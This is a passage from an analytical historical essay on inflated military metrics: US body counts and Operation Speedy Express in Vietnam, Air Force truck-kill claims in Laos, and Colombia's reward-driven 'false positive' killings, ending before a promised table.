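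The sergeant's figures also call for some caution, because his monthly death toll looks high. He estimated that a brigade of four battalions killed 1,200 to 1,500 people a month and that, if he were only 10 per cent right, 120 to 150 of these deaths were murders, "a My Lay each month". He thought the true proportion of murders was far above 10 per cent. The whole division, with ten battalions, averaged about 1,800 reported kills a month during Speedy Express, so an equal share for four battalions would have been roughly 730.

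The Army took the first letter seriously, at least in private. Its acting general counsel, R. Kenley Webster, asked a respected Vietnam veteran to review it anonymously. The reviewer wrote that an officer's career could depend on his results in Vietnam, and that some units also tied rest, leave and decorations to the body count. Under such conditions, he wrote, the pressure to kill indiscriminately, or at least to report every Vietnamese casualty as an enemy, "would seem to be practically irresistible". He was judging incentives and had not investigated any particular killing, but he had no obvious reason to embarrass the Army.

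Webster recommended that the secretary of the Army confer with Westmoreland and General Creighton Abrams, who had succeeded Westmoreland in Vietnam. The secretary and Abrams discussed the allegations but started no investigation. In August 1971 the Army's criminal investigators were trying to identify the sergeant, according to an Army memo, to keep his complaints from reaching Dellums. They tentatively identified him in September, but senior officials ended the inquiry that month, and Turse found no record that anyone had interviewed him.

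In April 1969, while Speedy Express was still going on, Ewell received command of II Field Force, then the largest US combat command in the world. He later became the senior American military adviser at the Paris talks. Daddis notes that Abrams considered the security of the population a better measure than the body count, but never revised his headquarters' metrics. Ewell may have earned his promotion on other grounds too, but an ambitious colonel could see that the general with the highest count had been promoted, and had little reason to act on Abrams's stated preference.

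The National Liberation Front, the Vietcong's political organisation, reported in December 1969 that the division had killed 3,000 people in four months, mostly old people, women and children. American officials almost certainly dismissed this as propaganda. In June 1972, Kevin Buckley of *Newsweek* estimated that as many as 5,000 civilians had died, according to NZPA-Reuter's *MEKONG TOLL*. He had worked with Alexander Shimkin, who spoke Vietnamese and interviewed people in the delta. *The Vietnam Exposé That Wasn’t*, published in The Nation, reports that their editors had held the story for months and cut it heavily.

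The Army's inspector general examined the matter in the same year and found "a fairly solid case" for several thousand civilian casualties, as quoted in HistoryNet's *Praising ‘Unparalled’ Pioneers of Tactical Innovation*. The range usually given is 5,000 to 7,000, and *Vietnam War body count controversy*, an encyclopedia article, also cites the inspector general's estimate. In military usage "casualties" can include the wounded, though later writers often treat these as deaths. The estimate is still remarkable because it came from within the Army, which had an interest in a low figure.

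### Ewell and Hunt's defence

*Sharpening the Combat Edge* (Ewell and Hunt, 1974), an official Army study, describes how Ewell and Hunt systematically combined military judgment, data and simple problem-solving in everything from personnel and helicopter maintenance to intelligence, tactics and pacification. To them, this seemed to produce "sizable increases in both overall performance and efficiency". If they were right, at least part of the rise in the kill ratio came from getting more soldiers and helicopters into action and using them better.

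In the preface, they concede that they often could not determine which factors had made operations go well, or whether good ideas or good execution deserved the credit. Where some of the data had been lost, they filled the gaps from memory. The more they measured "performance" by reported enemy dead, the less they could use their analysis to answer the main charge against them, because better use of helicopters would raise that figure whether the crews found more guerrillas or more farmers.

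Truthdig's *Mortal Sins of Omission* quotes the two men acknowledging that critics had accused the division of an "obsession with body count" that was wrong in itself or led to undesirable practices. According to SpeedReaders' *The 9th Infantry Division in Vietnam*, however, their study does not mention Speedy Express. This is a strange omission from a book about the division's successes, since the operation was supposedly its greatest.

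Hunt later wrote a second book, which addresses the shortage of captured weapons and presents the division's work as a way to speed up pacification. In a 2006 interview he denied that the division had fired artillery near villages and said he found it "unbelievable" that soldiers would shoot innocent people merely to raise a count. But Robert Gard, who commanded the division's artillery, said he had never heard of any restriction on firing in or near villages, and he had once argued with Ewell over shelling a village from which mortar fire had come.

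Ewell's debriefing report, written in September 1969, falls between these accounts. He wrote that the division had stressed the "discriminate and selective use of firepower", but he compared the countryside to the battlefields of Verdun in areas where it had not applied this emphasis or could not. He accepted that the damage was severe in places but presented it as a failure to follow the division's policy, while the sergeant thought the policy had caused it.

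### What officers told the Army and Kinnard

Speedy Express was an extreme case, and the two surveys of officers give a better idea of whether the pressure extended beyond one division. The first was the Army War College's Study on Military Professionalism, which Westmoreland commissioned in 1970 after the Army's inquiry into My Lai. It drew on questionnaires and discussions with several hundred officers, many of them students at Army schools. In his memoir, Schwarzkopf called the study "especially damning" on body counts. He retold the story of a captain whose headquarters had pressed him so hard for numbers that he almost fought a South Vietnamese officer over which unit could claim some enemy body parts.

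The study covered the ethical climate of the whole officer corps, and body counts were only one part of that. Its participants were not a random sample of commanders in Vietnam, and the researchers did not check reported counts against actual bodies. The study is good evidence that officers felt pressure to submit false reports and talked about it among themselves, but it can't be used to estimate how much body counts were inflated. Because Westmoreland ordered the study, it is also hard to argue that the Army's leaders heard of the problem only from outsiders.

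In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general who had become a political scientist, sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. Frank Jones, in an account of Kinnard's book *The War Managers*, reports that 64 per cent completed it. Of those who did, 61 per cent said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55 per cent called the kill ratio a misleading way to estimate progress.

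About 111 generals replied, so roughly 68 chose "often inflated". Even if every general who did not reply had disagreed, 39 per cent of all 173 would still have held this view; if all had agreed, the figure would have been 75 per cent. But Kinnard collected opinions, few generals would have counted bodies themselves, and each could have understood "often" differently. By 1974 they also knew how badly the war had gone, which may have made them more inclined to find fault with its statistics.

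Kinnard promised anonymity, which probably made the answers franker. Westmoreland later telephoned him several times to find out who had made a particular comment, but Kinnard refused to tell him. The generals' comments are often harsher than the percentages. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes one general who wrote that many commanders made false reports "to prevent their own relief", and another who never believed the reports of one of his division commanders. A third wondered how many American soldiers had died on missions to count bodies, which no estimate of the count's inflation measures.

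### Headquarters and its totals

Historians have challenged each part of the familiar story that the Army measured the war by body counts, that the counts were lies, and that the Army therefore did not know it was losing. Daddis (2009) points out in *A Problem of Metrics* that headquarters tracked much else. Askonas, who relies largely on Daddis, counts more than 180 metrics, including the Hamlet Evaluation System, which rated the government's control of villages. He argues that Westmoreland knew the limits of the body count and did not depend on it too heavily.

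Askonas also thinks the overall totals were fairly accurate. He judges that the American estimates were off by no more than 15 or 20 per cent, based on what is now known about North Vietnamese losses. Small infantry patrols were most prone to exaggerate, but in his account artillery and bombing produced the largest share of the count, and assessments of those attacks were more cautious.

*The War in Numbers* reaches a similar conclusion about the totals with a different argument. It accepts that units exaggerated wildly, but estimates that fewer than half of the communist soldiers who died were killed or died where the Americans or South Vietnamese could see their bodies. Disease killed some, and troops could seldom inspect the places that artillery and aircraft had hit. This last point is in tension with Askonas's argument, because cautious assessments of bombing are of limited value if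 troops could seldom check the results.

The available totals cannot confirm a figure as precise as 15 or 20 per cent. The Americans claimed to have killed 851,000 communist soldiers from 1965 to 1972. Hanoi later gave its losses as 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing. The American figure is 23 per cent below Hanoi's count of the dead, or 39 per cent below Hanoi's total if all the missing died. But Hanoi's numbers cover a longer period and seem to be rough estimates. They are consistent with an American total that was either reasonably accurate or considerably too low.

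An accurate total would not show that the individual reports were accurate. Suppose that 100 enemy soldiers die in a province and the Americans find 50 of the bodies. If their units add 30 dead civilians and invent another 20 bodies, the total will be correct, but half of the entries will be false. The total would still serve Westmoreland's purpose of tracking attrition, but the false entries would hide the deaths of 30 villagers and mislead anyone trying to judge which commander is fighting well.

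For this reason, most of the revisionist case is compatible with the evidence from Speedy Express. Askonas himself says the worst problems occurred in the field, where officers relied too much on the count and the people who collected it were also judged by it. He calls Ewell's division perhaps the most egregious example. Daddis uses the political scientist Scott Gartner's idea of a "dominant indicator", the central measure an organisation relies on when it has more information than it can absorb. Daddis thinks headquarters never found a useful one, but the body count plainly served as one for many field commanders, since their superiors kept asking for it.

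Askonas's defence of headquarters is weaker on enemy strength, the other half of the crossover calculation. Westmoreland needed an honest estimate of that strength to know whether the enemy was shrinking, and in 1967 his own headquarters prevented one. According to *The War in Numbers*, the chief of intelligence, Major General Joseph McChristian, was ready by May to raise the estimates. His new figures would have roughly doubled the number of political personnel and added more than 50 per cent to the guerrillas and militia. Westmoreland, worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react, blocked the change.

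The CIA then pressed for higher figures at a series of conferences that summer. Even the lowest numbers military analysts could argue for were producing a total well above 400,000, but the press had already been given a figure of 297,000. Davidson, who had replaced McChristian, told his officers that headquarters would not accept more than the published figure. Abrams and Westmoreland suggested leaving the militias out. In October the official total fell to 235,852, because it no longer included the militias or the political personnel.

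The pressure soon affected estimates of regular troops as well. Headquarters listed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese units in the South for 31 January 1968, as the communists' Tet Offensive was beginning. By July its analysts put the January figure at 93,501. The officers responsible for the estimate could make the enemy look weaker without inventing any deaths, by changing the categories or insisting on a downward trend. Headquarters produced this false report for an audience in Washington, and a perfect body count would not have corrected it.

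Even an accurate count would not have corrected what Askonas considers the largest error. American leaders greatly underestimated how many losses Hanoi would accept and how far the enemy could control those losses by avoiding battle. Commanders who knew the exact number of dead could still have believed that a few more months of killing would be enough, because the count did not measure the enemy's willingness to accept losses or ability to limit them.

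*Body counts and "success" in the Vietnam and Korean Wars* (Gartner and Myers, 1994) examines the measure in both conflicts. In Korea, territory stopped being a good guide to success after the spring of 1951, when the large advances and retreats ended. Another History News Network article traces the American body count to the stalemate that followed. This was a decade before McNamara became defense secretary, so his enthusiasm for statistics cannot be the main reason the Army counted bodies. Like Daddis's account, the comparison suggests that the Army did so because of the kind of war it was fighting.

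Although the reason for counting bodies was the same in both wars, the effects could differ. In Korea the two armies faced each other across a line, and most of the people just beyond it were probably soldiers. A commander there who wanted a higher count could waste his men in pointless attacks or lie about the number killed. In the Mekong Delta he could also declare that the people in the fields were the enemy.

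### How many of the dead were civilians

Nobody knows what share of the American count consisted of civilians. For Speedy Express, the inspector general's estimate of 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties equals 46 to 64 per cent of the 10,899 reported dead. Civilians made up that share of the count only if all of those casualties died and units reported every one of them as an enemy. Some probably survived their wounds, and units probably left some of the dead out of the count, so the true share could be well below this range. A share near zero, though, is very hard to reconcile with the few weapons recovered and the witness accounts.

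Louis Janowski, an adviser in the delta, thought that some helicopter operations killed people almost at random. In a 1970 report he wrote that if 8 per cent of an area's population was Vietcong, about 8 per cent of the people killed there would be Vietcong. He had flown on these missions and helped evacuate wounded children and old people, but he had not counted the dead. His comparison applied to one type of helicopter operation, not to the infantry.

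The best-known estimate for the whole war is by the historian Guenter Lewy, in *America in Vietnam* (1978). The Defense Department reported 950,765 communist dead from 1965 to 1974. Lewy reduced this by 30 per cent, because officials believed the count was inflated by about that much, and then assumed that a third of the remainder were civilians. That left about 444,000 soldiers. Hanoi's later figure of 1.1 million dead makes his estimate look much too low for all communist losses. Lewy could still be right about who was in the American count, since most of Hanoi's dead may have died where no American could count them.

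Criminal files do little to establish the proportion, because they contain only the incidents that somebody reported. Their official categories are also unreliable. Deborah Nelson, a journalist who studied the Army's war-crimes records, found summaries of more than 500 allegations in cases that the Army had closed as unfounded, unsubstantiated or lacking evidence. Roughly a quarter of these cases included allegations that the Army's own investigators had confirmed.

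Better statistical work is becoming possible. *Beyond body counts* (2025) is one of the first systematic attempts to clean the US government's wartime data files on ground combat, which record incidents that each side started. Researchers could use such files to look for units whose reported kills rose without a matching rise in captured weapons or in their own losses. But the files still depend on what the units chose to report, and they usually won't reveal when a unit killed a farmer and recorded him as a guerrilla.

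## Sorties and destroyed trucks in the air war over Vietnam and Laos

Aircrews flying over jungle, often at night, could seldom check what they had hit, whereas infantry units could at least search a battlefield for bodies. Air commanders therefore counted flights and relied on the crews' own reports of damage. Reports from the campaign against supply trucks in Laos became a tally, which Air Force officers later tested in several ways.

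### Sorties as a measure of effort

A sortie counts the same whether the pilot destroys the target or bombs an empty hillside. CHECO (2020), a formerly secret Air Force study of the air war in Laos in 1970 and 1971, describes an example from October 1970, when B-52s began bombing four areas where roads entered Laos from North Vietnam. After a week, planners discovered that the bombs in one area had been landing an average of 1,600 feet from the aiming point because of an error in the charts.

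Accurate bombing could also stop being useful. After about a month, the explosions had pulverized the soil so thoroughly that North Vietnamese crews could clear a new road through it fairly quickly. When one set of strikes brought down a rockslide 200 yards long and at least 20 feet high, the crews removed it in a day while under bombardment.

Sortie totals also lump together very different aircraft. In the 1970–71 dry season, crews of the AC-130 gunship, a transport plane with side-firing cannon and night sensors, claimed 9.7 trucks destroyed or damaged per sortie against trucks, while F-4 fighter-bomber crews claimed about 0.3. The gunship claims were inflated, but only a very large correction would close a thirtyfold gap.

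Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968, is the campaign most often accused of pursuing high sortie counts. The Naval History and Heritage Command counts 152,399 attack sorties by Navy and Marine aircraft and 153,784 by the Air Force. The totals differ by less than 1 per cent, which is consistent with the common charge that the services competed to fly the most, but an even division of the work could have produced the same result.

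Critics also accuse commanders of sending aircraft out with partial bomb loads during a munitions shortage in 1966 to keep the sortie rate up. With 600 bombs, a commander can send 100 aircraft carrying six each or 200 carrying three. The second plan doubles the sorties and exposes twice as many crews to anti-aircraft fire, but drops the same number of bombs. Sortie totals cannot show whether commanders did this. Testing the accusation would require monthly records of bombs carried per flight and evidence of why the loads were small, since a lighter load can also help an aircraft fly farther.

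The foreword to Van Staaveren's *Gradual Failure* (2002), an official history of the air war over North Vietnam in 1965 and 1966, describes an Air Force operating with "so many restraints and to so little effect". Those restraints could have made the bombing ineffective even if nobody had cared about the sortie rate.

### From a sensor to a claimed truck

By 1966 McNamara had concluded that bombing the North was failing and asked a group of scientists for an alternative. They proposed a barrier of electronic sensors and aircraft across the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and paths in southern Laos that supplied North Vietnamese forces in the South. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), the Air Force's official history, describes the resulting surveillance system, Igloo White, whose computers were at Nakhon Phanom, an air base in Thailand. From November 1968 to March 1972, Igloo White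 supported seven bombing campaigns called Commando Hunt. The odd-numbered campaigns took place in the dry seasons, when most of the trucks moved.

Aircraft dropped strings of seismic and acoustic sensors along known roads, and an aircraft circling overhead relayed their signals to Thailand. The computer estimated a convoy's size, speed and direction from the order and timing of the signals. If sensors 660 feet apart responded 30 seconds apart, for example, the trucks were travelling at 15 miles an hour and would reach a point two miles ahead in eight minutes.

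In a technique called Commando Bolt, an intelligence officer watched for convoys on a display and used the computer to predict when one would pass a chosen point. A controller radioed the time and place to an aircraft, whose crew tried to make their bombs explode there as the trucks arrived. The method failed if the drivers changed speed. Colonel Thomas Mathews, one of the centre's last commanders, thought the chance of placing bombs close enough to a truck was "extremely small". Major General Alton Slay, who directed operations at the campaign's headquarters, the Seventh Air Force, doubted that anyone could prove the technique had destroyed a single truck. Between October 1970 and April 1971, crews claimed to have destroyed 338 trucks in 2,586 of these strikes. CHECO notes that Air Force analysts thought these claims were conservative, because weather hid the results of many strikes.

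Most attacks on trucks depended less directly on the sensors. In the 1969–70 season, the centre passed only about 4 per cent of the truck movements it processed to the airborne command post. The command post passed about an eighth of those to a strike aircraft or a forward air controller (an airman who finds targets and directs other aircraft to them), so only about one movement in 200 reached someone who could act on it. By March and April 1971 the centre was passing on about 30 per cent, and crews credited these warnings with a fifth of the trucks they claimed. Nobody could tell how many of those trucks the crews would have found without them.

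The sensors also counted some trucks twice. A truck that stopped for fuel or repairs and then set off again could register as a new one. Captain Eugene Taylor examined the records of four nights in March 1971 and found that at least 40 per cent of each night's signals came from trucks the system had already counted that night.

### What counted as a destroyed truck

Crews reported the results of their own attacks, and the claims more than tripled in two years.

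| Campaign | Dry season | Claimed destroyed | Claimed damaged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commando Hunt I | 1968–69 | 4,356 | 1,653 | 6,009 |
| Commando Hunt III | 1969–70 | 6,428 | 3,604 | 10,032 |
| Commando Hunt V | 1970–71 | 16,226 | 4,700 | 20,926 |
| Commando Hunt VII | 1971–72 | – | – | 10,689 |

The meaning of "destroyed" changed during these years. According to Nalty, a truck in the first campaign counted as destroyed if a hit immobilized it, even a hit by a 20-millimetre shell, but only as damaged if a bomb blast overturned it. In late 1970, AC-130 crews began to count a truck as destroyed if a 40-millimetre round hit it directly and as damaged if the round landed just short. No higher headquarters had ordered this change, and CHECO calls it inexplicable. But the crews had some grounds for it, because their new incendiary ammunition seemed powerful and experience suggested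 that fragments from near misses did considerable harm.

Near the end of the 1970–71 season, the Air Force tested the assumption at Bien Hoa, an air base in South Vietnam, by having gunships fire at standard American trucks. Near misses did no significant damage except flat tyres. Direct hits did not destroy a truck unless it exploded or caught fire, and some did only minor, easily repaired damage. The Seventh Air Force then ordered gunship crews to report a truck as destroyed only if it exploded or burned. Even this rule could overstate the number destroyed, because the test also showed that a truck could survive a sustained fire.

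Headquarters estimated what the crews would have reported under the new rule. The AC-130s' total of destroyed trucks fell from 10,112 to 4,595, and their total of damaged trucks rose from 2,629 to 6,137. For all aircraft, the number of trucks destroyed that season fell from 16,226 to about 11,000, but the Seventh Air Force never withdrew the original figure.

Much of the exaggeration therefore came from a bad definition that crews could apply honestly, and there is less evidence that they lied. Nalty quotes one commander who suspected that forward air controllers were "telling commanders what they want to hear", but another insisted that his wing claimed only trucks that had blown up or burned. The record does not show that crews received leave or medals for trucks, as some infantrymen reportedly did for bodies. But headquarters used the claims to compare aircraft and judge the campaign,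 so it had a reason to welcome high ones.

The crews' own reports gave reason to doubt the truck claims. Between the 1969–70 and 1970–71 seasons, the number of claimed trucks doubled, but the fires and secondary explosions reported in attacks on trucks fell from about 22,000 to about 16,000. If the claims were right, the fires and explosions should have increased too, just as the claims in the Mekong Delta should have come with more captured weapons.

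### Missing wrecks and impossible sums

Between December 1969 and June 1970, reconnaissance crews tried to photograph 4,747 claimed truck kills. They got good pictures of most of the locations and confirmed 171 kills, less than 4 per cent of the claims. The commander of the reconnaissance wing accepted that some coordinates were wrong, that trees hid some wrecks and that the enemy had dragged others under cover, but he still thought the crews should have confirmed many more. The photographs cannot establish the true number of kills, but they gave the Air Force good reason to doubt the claims a year before it changed the rule.

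As another check, sensors detected about 4,500 more trucks entering Laos than returning to North Vietnam during the 1970–71 season. CHECO adds 1,500 for trucks that the sensors missed or that were already in Laos, so at most 6,000 could have been lost, compared with 20,926 claimed as destroyed or damaged. On these figures, readers should have discounted the claims by about 70 per cent. Some of the difference may be real damage, since American crews could hit a truck again after North Vietnamese mechanics had repaired it.

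When Air Force headquarters for the Pacific raised a similar discrepancy in 1970, the Seventh Air Force answered that many trucks used roads without sensors. That was true, but if sensors missed trucks entering Laos, they also missed trucks leaving for South Vietnam, so more supplies were getting through than the Seventh Air Force reported.

The size of the truck fleet also suggested that the claims were inflated. Analysts in Thailand estimated that about 3,375 trucks were operating in southern Laos at the end of the 1970–71 season, less than a sixth of the number that crews had claimed in the previous seven months. The claims also exceeded the estimated number of trucks in all of North Vietnam, where American aircraft were still photographing thousands. The North Vietnamese asked their allies for a record 5,000 to 6,000 trucks for the following year, which was a sign of heavy losses but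 far too few to replace 20,000. Nalty adds that orders placed in 1971 may have been for the coming offensive.

The Defense Intelligence Agency encouraged the Seventh Air Force to keep converting counts of explosions and wrecked trucks into tons of supplies destroyed, but the CIA called this a "numbers game" and argued that the only valid test was what the enemy could do in South Vietnam. Leonard Sullivan, a senior Pentagon research official, wrote that scepticism about truck kills ranked second only to disbelief in the Army's body count. He reasoned that if the claims were true, there should have been at least ten wrecks for every mile of road and trail.

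Analysts relied on assumptions to convert the damage into tons of lost supplies. In the first campaign, they counted each destroyed truck as 2.09 tons. By the 1969–70 season, they counted a truck heading south as one ton and a truck heading north as empty, and they counted each secondary explosion or fire in a storage area as 750 pounds, later raised to 1,000. They also estimated that the first campaign had killed 20,723 people, partly by multiplying the number of bombs dropped on each kind of target by the number of deaths a bomb was likely to cause, so more bombing automatically raised the estimate of enemy dead. Nalty compares this way of estimating deaths to metaphysics, and the Seventh Air Force gave it up.

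Before the last campaign, planners added up the supply figures for the previous four campaigns, from late 1969 to 1971. They had estimated that 135,360 tons entered southern Laos. Of this, bombing had supposedly destroyed 99,494 tons, the enemy had used 53,304 tons to run and defend the trail, and 15,290 tons had reached South Vietnam and Cambodia. These three amounts total 168,088 tons, almost 33,000 more than the estimate of what had entered.

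The planners kept the figures for supplies entering and leaving but cut the estimate of supplies destroyed by more than a third. They were reassured that the new total was close to an estimate from the centre in Thailand, but the centre's method also used the crews' truck claims, so the two estimates were not independent. The planners concluded that the enemy had enough supplies in reserve for about a month of sustained combat and could not greatly increase large-unit fighting while American troops withdrew. On 30 March 1972 North Vietnamese divisions invaded the South, some with tanks that had come down the trail.

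Nobody knew what share of the supplies got through. The Seventh Air Force estimated that under 12 per cent of about 60,000 tons did in 1970–71. Its method subtracted trucks that crews claimed to have destroyed beyond the last sensors, so a false claim lowered the estimate. General William Momyer, who had earlier commanded the Seventh Air Force, later put the share at about a quarter. Thomas Thayer, the Pentagon analyst, thought over two-thirds of what started down the trail reached the battlefield. Major General George Keegan, the Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief in 1968 and 1969, believed bombing could impede at most 10 to 15 per cent of the enemy's supply effort.

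### The case for the campaign

General David Jones, a former vice commander of the Seventh Air Force, objected to judging the campaign by the number of trucks destroyed. Its purpose was to keep supplies out of South Vietnam, and he said it could have been completely successful and "killed zero trucks". Sullivan distrusted the tally but thought the bombing was working. A disabled truck needed a replacement while mechanics repaired it, and the gunners and road crews who protected the trail used supplies that could otherwise have gone south.

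A study sponsored by the Office of the Secretary of Defense after the 1969–70 campaign found that 85 per cent of the enemy's supplies had come from sources the bombing did not touch, and that North Vietnam's allies paid for most of the damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that the study could not explain why the North Vietnamese kept expanding a supply system that supposedly had spare capacity. This is a fair question, but the North Vietnamese may have been preparing for a larger offensive, or spreading traffic over more roads so that each bomb did less harm.

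Interruptions in the bombing provide better evidence for the defenders. When missiles or other missions kept the B-52s away from the border roads in the winter of 1970–71, the North Vietnamese quickly repaired the roads and moved large amounts of supplies, even though smaller aircraft were still attacking. In April 1972, after the invasion had drawn American aircraft away from the trail, the estimated share of supplies that reached their destination rose from an average of 16 per cent over the previous five months to 50 per cent. The April data were patchy, and the North Vietnamese had an invasion to supply. Still, both episodes suggest that the bombing delayed supplies. It is less clear that it reduced the total, since Pentagon analysts found that the attacks on the border roads had caused no significant fall in the amount entering Laos in 1970–71.

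Momyer's strongest evidence was that the enemy made no major attack in the spring of 1971, when American troops were leaving and South Vietnam was vulnerable. But the North Vietnamese may have chosen to wait until more Americans had left. They also needed very few supplies to keep fighting at a low level. Sceptics in Washington estimated that they needed 10 to 15 truckloads a day, so even if aircraft had stopped 85 of every 100 trucks, the rest could have been enough.

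The United States spent over $2 billion to set up the system and about $200 million a year to run it, and lost about 150 aircraft in the four dry seasons. But the aircraft losses were less than a third of those in Rolling Thunder, and the bombs fell mostly on remote jungle rather than near North Vietnam's cities.

### Sensors without observers

Commando Hunt is the closest early precedent for using sensors to pursue an area-denial objective. Commanders wanted to keep traffic off certain roads, sensors detected movement there, and aircraft could attack a place without anyone having seen what was in it. In March 1972, F-4s loaded with bomblets circled within five minutes of selected sensor strings. When a string began transmitting, the centre alerted an aircraft, which dropped bomblets on the sensors.

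Planners also relaxed a check on suspected truck parks and supply depots. Before approving an attack, they had previously required a photograph or a sighting to confirm acoustic sensor data. But reconnaissance flights tended to warn the enemy, so in the 1971–72 campaign the centre could request a strike based on sensor data alone. That data was sometimes wrong, and one targeting officer recalled that voices on the tapes could be radio interference from an airfield in Thailand or from the Saigon police.

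A seismic sensor registers vibration but cannot identify who caused it. When officers considered using the network to police a ceasefire in 1972, General Lucius Clay, by then the Air Force commander in the Pacific, warned that it could not tell friendly, enemy and neutral traffic apart. The CIA's road-watch teams, who observed the trail from the ground, could in principle have told them apart. Jones preferred sensors, partly because aircraft had to stop bombing wherever a team was present. Replacing the teams with sensors removed that restriction, but it also removed observers who might have recognized civilians.

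The North Vietnamese learned to exploit how the Americans counted destroyed trucks. They built dummy trucks and put cans of fuel in wrecked ones, so that gunfire would ignite the fuel and aircrews would see a burning truck. The stricter rule of 1971 was still open to this trick because it counted fire as one of two signs of success.

People still made the decisions that an autonomous weapon would make. Officers interpreted the signals and chose targets, and aircrews usually searched for the trucks before firing. The computer predicted where a convoy would be, but nobody rewarded it for destroyed trucks and it did not change its methods to raise the count. A weapon trained on the crews' reports from 1970–71 would have received full credit for a 40-millimetre hit that left a truck fit to drive, and under the later rule it could have received the same credit for setting fire to a wreck.

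## Statistical studies of Colombia's rewarded kills and Vietnam's scored bombing

Gunships over the crowded farmland of the Mekong Delta would have hit some civilians whatever the 9th Infantry Division's commanders demanded. To work out how many deaths the demand for body counts caused, researchers would need to know how many civilians the division would have killed under different orders, and the records and testimony can't show that. Nobody can observe the same division in the same months under both sets of orders, so researchers compare places that were similar except in the pressure or force they faced.

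Economists have studied Colombia's rewarded kills and Vietnam's scored bombing statistically. In Colombia, where the army rewarded kills from about 2003 to 2008, they compared areas under officers who had more to gain from a high count with areas under officers who had less. For Vietnam, they used a rounding rule in a computer program that rated small settlements and helped American planners decide where to bomb. The rounding gave similar settlements different ratings almost at random. The Vietnam study supports a stronger causal claim because Colombian officers were not assigned at random.

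### Rewards for kills in Colombia

The war with Colombia's two largest guerrilla groups, FARC and ELN, dominated the presidential election that Álvaro Uribe won in 2002. The armed forces nearly tripled over the decade, from about 160,000 soldiers to 430,000, and the informal rewards for combat kills grew soon after Uribe took office. Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues (2020), in *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives*, list money, leave, medals, promotions and training courses among them. One soldier said that a killing brought 15 days' leave, and that soldiers tried to "earn" leave before important holidays. Another, who had witnessed as many as 25 killings of civilians, described a sergeant who was rewarded with a trip to the United States for a human rights course, then came back and carried on.

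In November 2005 the defence ministry put part of this system in writing in its secret Directive 29, which set payments for killing or capturing members of illegal armed groups, for seized weapons and for information. The payments were in principle for civilian informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some received them. The directive allowed at most 15 rewards for top leaders but any number for junior commanders and ordinary fighters. An operation could earn a reward without a superior's prior approval, and intelligence gathered afterwards could justify a killing.

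The outcomes a reward scheme does not pay for also matter. A Philippine police officer told Amnesty International that headquarters paid his unit 8,000 to 15,000 pesos for each drug suspect in an "encounter" and nothing for an arrest. Directive 29 paid for captures, but some Colombian commanders apparently did not want them. According to one soldier, his brigade commander said, "you talk to me about killings".

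Because guerrillas were difficult to find and dangerous to fight, soldiers and officers instead abducted civilians, or lured them to remote places, and killed them. They then put weapons on the bodies and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. They typically chose people they knew were not guerrillas, including petty criminals, homeless people and people with mental illnesses. From 2007, according to Sur's *Las Primeras Imputaciones de la JEP en los casos del Catatumbo*, soldiers in the Catatumbo region worked with civilians to recruit young men in Bogotá, nearby Soacha and other towns. They brought the victims from far away so that no one would recognise the bodies.

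Some of the staging was careless. Photographs published by the magazine *Semana* in 2010 show one victim with his right boot on his left foot and another with an ammunition magazine inside his boot. Soldiers placed a dead man's finger on the trigger of a weapon, but forensic tests showed that the weapon had not been fired.

The kills-to-weapons ratio would have been far less useful in Colombia than in the Mekong Delta, because soldiers planted weapons they had bought illegally or kept, unregistered, from earlier operations. Directive 29 also provided payments for weapons, so a planted rifle could support a claimed kill and bring a separate payment.

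Soldiers decided who was a guerrilla and also received the reward for killing him. The economist Canice Prendergast, whom Acemoglu and colleagues quote, advises against paying by results when one person "both diagnoses and cures the problem". Outside checks were also weak. In 2010 Philip Alston, who investigated the killings for the United Nations, reported estimates that as many as 98.5 per cent of alleged killings by the security forces went unpunished.

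The army's 11th Brigade illustrates how much could depend on a commander. A colonel who led a special unit there confessed to 57 false-positive killings. He said that the brigade's commander, also a colonel, set targets, advised subordinates on claiming rewards for dead civilians, and wanted to top the list of brigades by rebels killed. Officers who missed the targets lost their posts. A general then took over the brigade, investigated its unusually large number of reported kills, and dismissed the head of the special unit. Reported kills fell from 181 a year to 60. The general's rank, his character, or a decline in guerrilla activity may explain the drop, and one brigade is not enough evidence to separate them.

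### Comparing colonels with generals

The army grew faster than it could produce generals, so it gave colonels command of brigades that only generals had led before. Promotion to general, the hardest step in an officer's career, required 28 years' service, at least two postgraduate degrees and the approval of Congress. It was also competitive, because colonels led battalions, which outnumbered regular brigades almost ten to one. A colonel could use his brigade's results to stand out, whereas a general in the same post might still want a higher one but had already passed the main barrier.

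Acemoglu and colleagues therefore treat command by a colonel as a stronger form of the same incentive. For each year from 2000 to 2010, they estimated the share of brigades operating in each of 893 municipalities that colonels led. The army did not supply its historical records, so they reconstructed its structure from old versions of its website and newspaper reports. They asked whether killings of civilians rose more from 2003 onward in municipalities where colonels led a larger share of the brigades.

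If such killings rose by five in an area under colonels and by three in a similar area under generals, this design would attribute the extra two to the colonels' stronger motive. The shared increase of three might have come from the rewards, a bigger army or something else, and the design cannot identify which.

The study also compares places with weak and strong courts. It extends the multitask model by adding a harmful task, killing civilians, that soldiers can pass off as the useful one. In simplified form, the army rewards

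rebels killed + α × civilians killed,

where α, a number between 0 and 1, reflects how easily soldiers can present a murdered civilian as a rebel. Good courts keep α low, because investigators may expose the murder. Weak courts should therefore lead to more killings of civilians during the incentive years. They need not lead to more killings of rebels, and could lead to fewer if murdering civilians takes up time that soldiers would have spent fighting.

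This gives a way to distinguish murder from accident. If the dead civilians were only accidental victims of real combat, weak courts would encourage more combat, since soldiers could claim the accidental deaths too. Places with weak courts would then have more rebel deaths as well as more civilian deaths.

Acemoglu and colleagues measured the quality of courts by the share of complaints against public officials that concerned judicial officials. The complaints dated from 1995 to 1999, before the incentives began. They used a share because a raw count would have made courts look good wherever people rarely complained about any official.

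Their figures for killings come from CINEP, a Jesuit research organisation that draws on newspapers and on reports from local groups, especially the clergy. They had good reason not to use the government's figures, which imply that more than 50,000 guerrillas were killed, captured or demobilised between 2002 and 2007, although estimates put the guerrillas' strength at about 15,000 around that time. Recruitment could account for some of the difference, but the total resembles the American claims to have hit more trucks in Laos than the enemy seemed to own.

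### The size of the differences

The table gives yearly averages per municipality. The bottom row gives the average share of brigades that colonels led.

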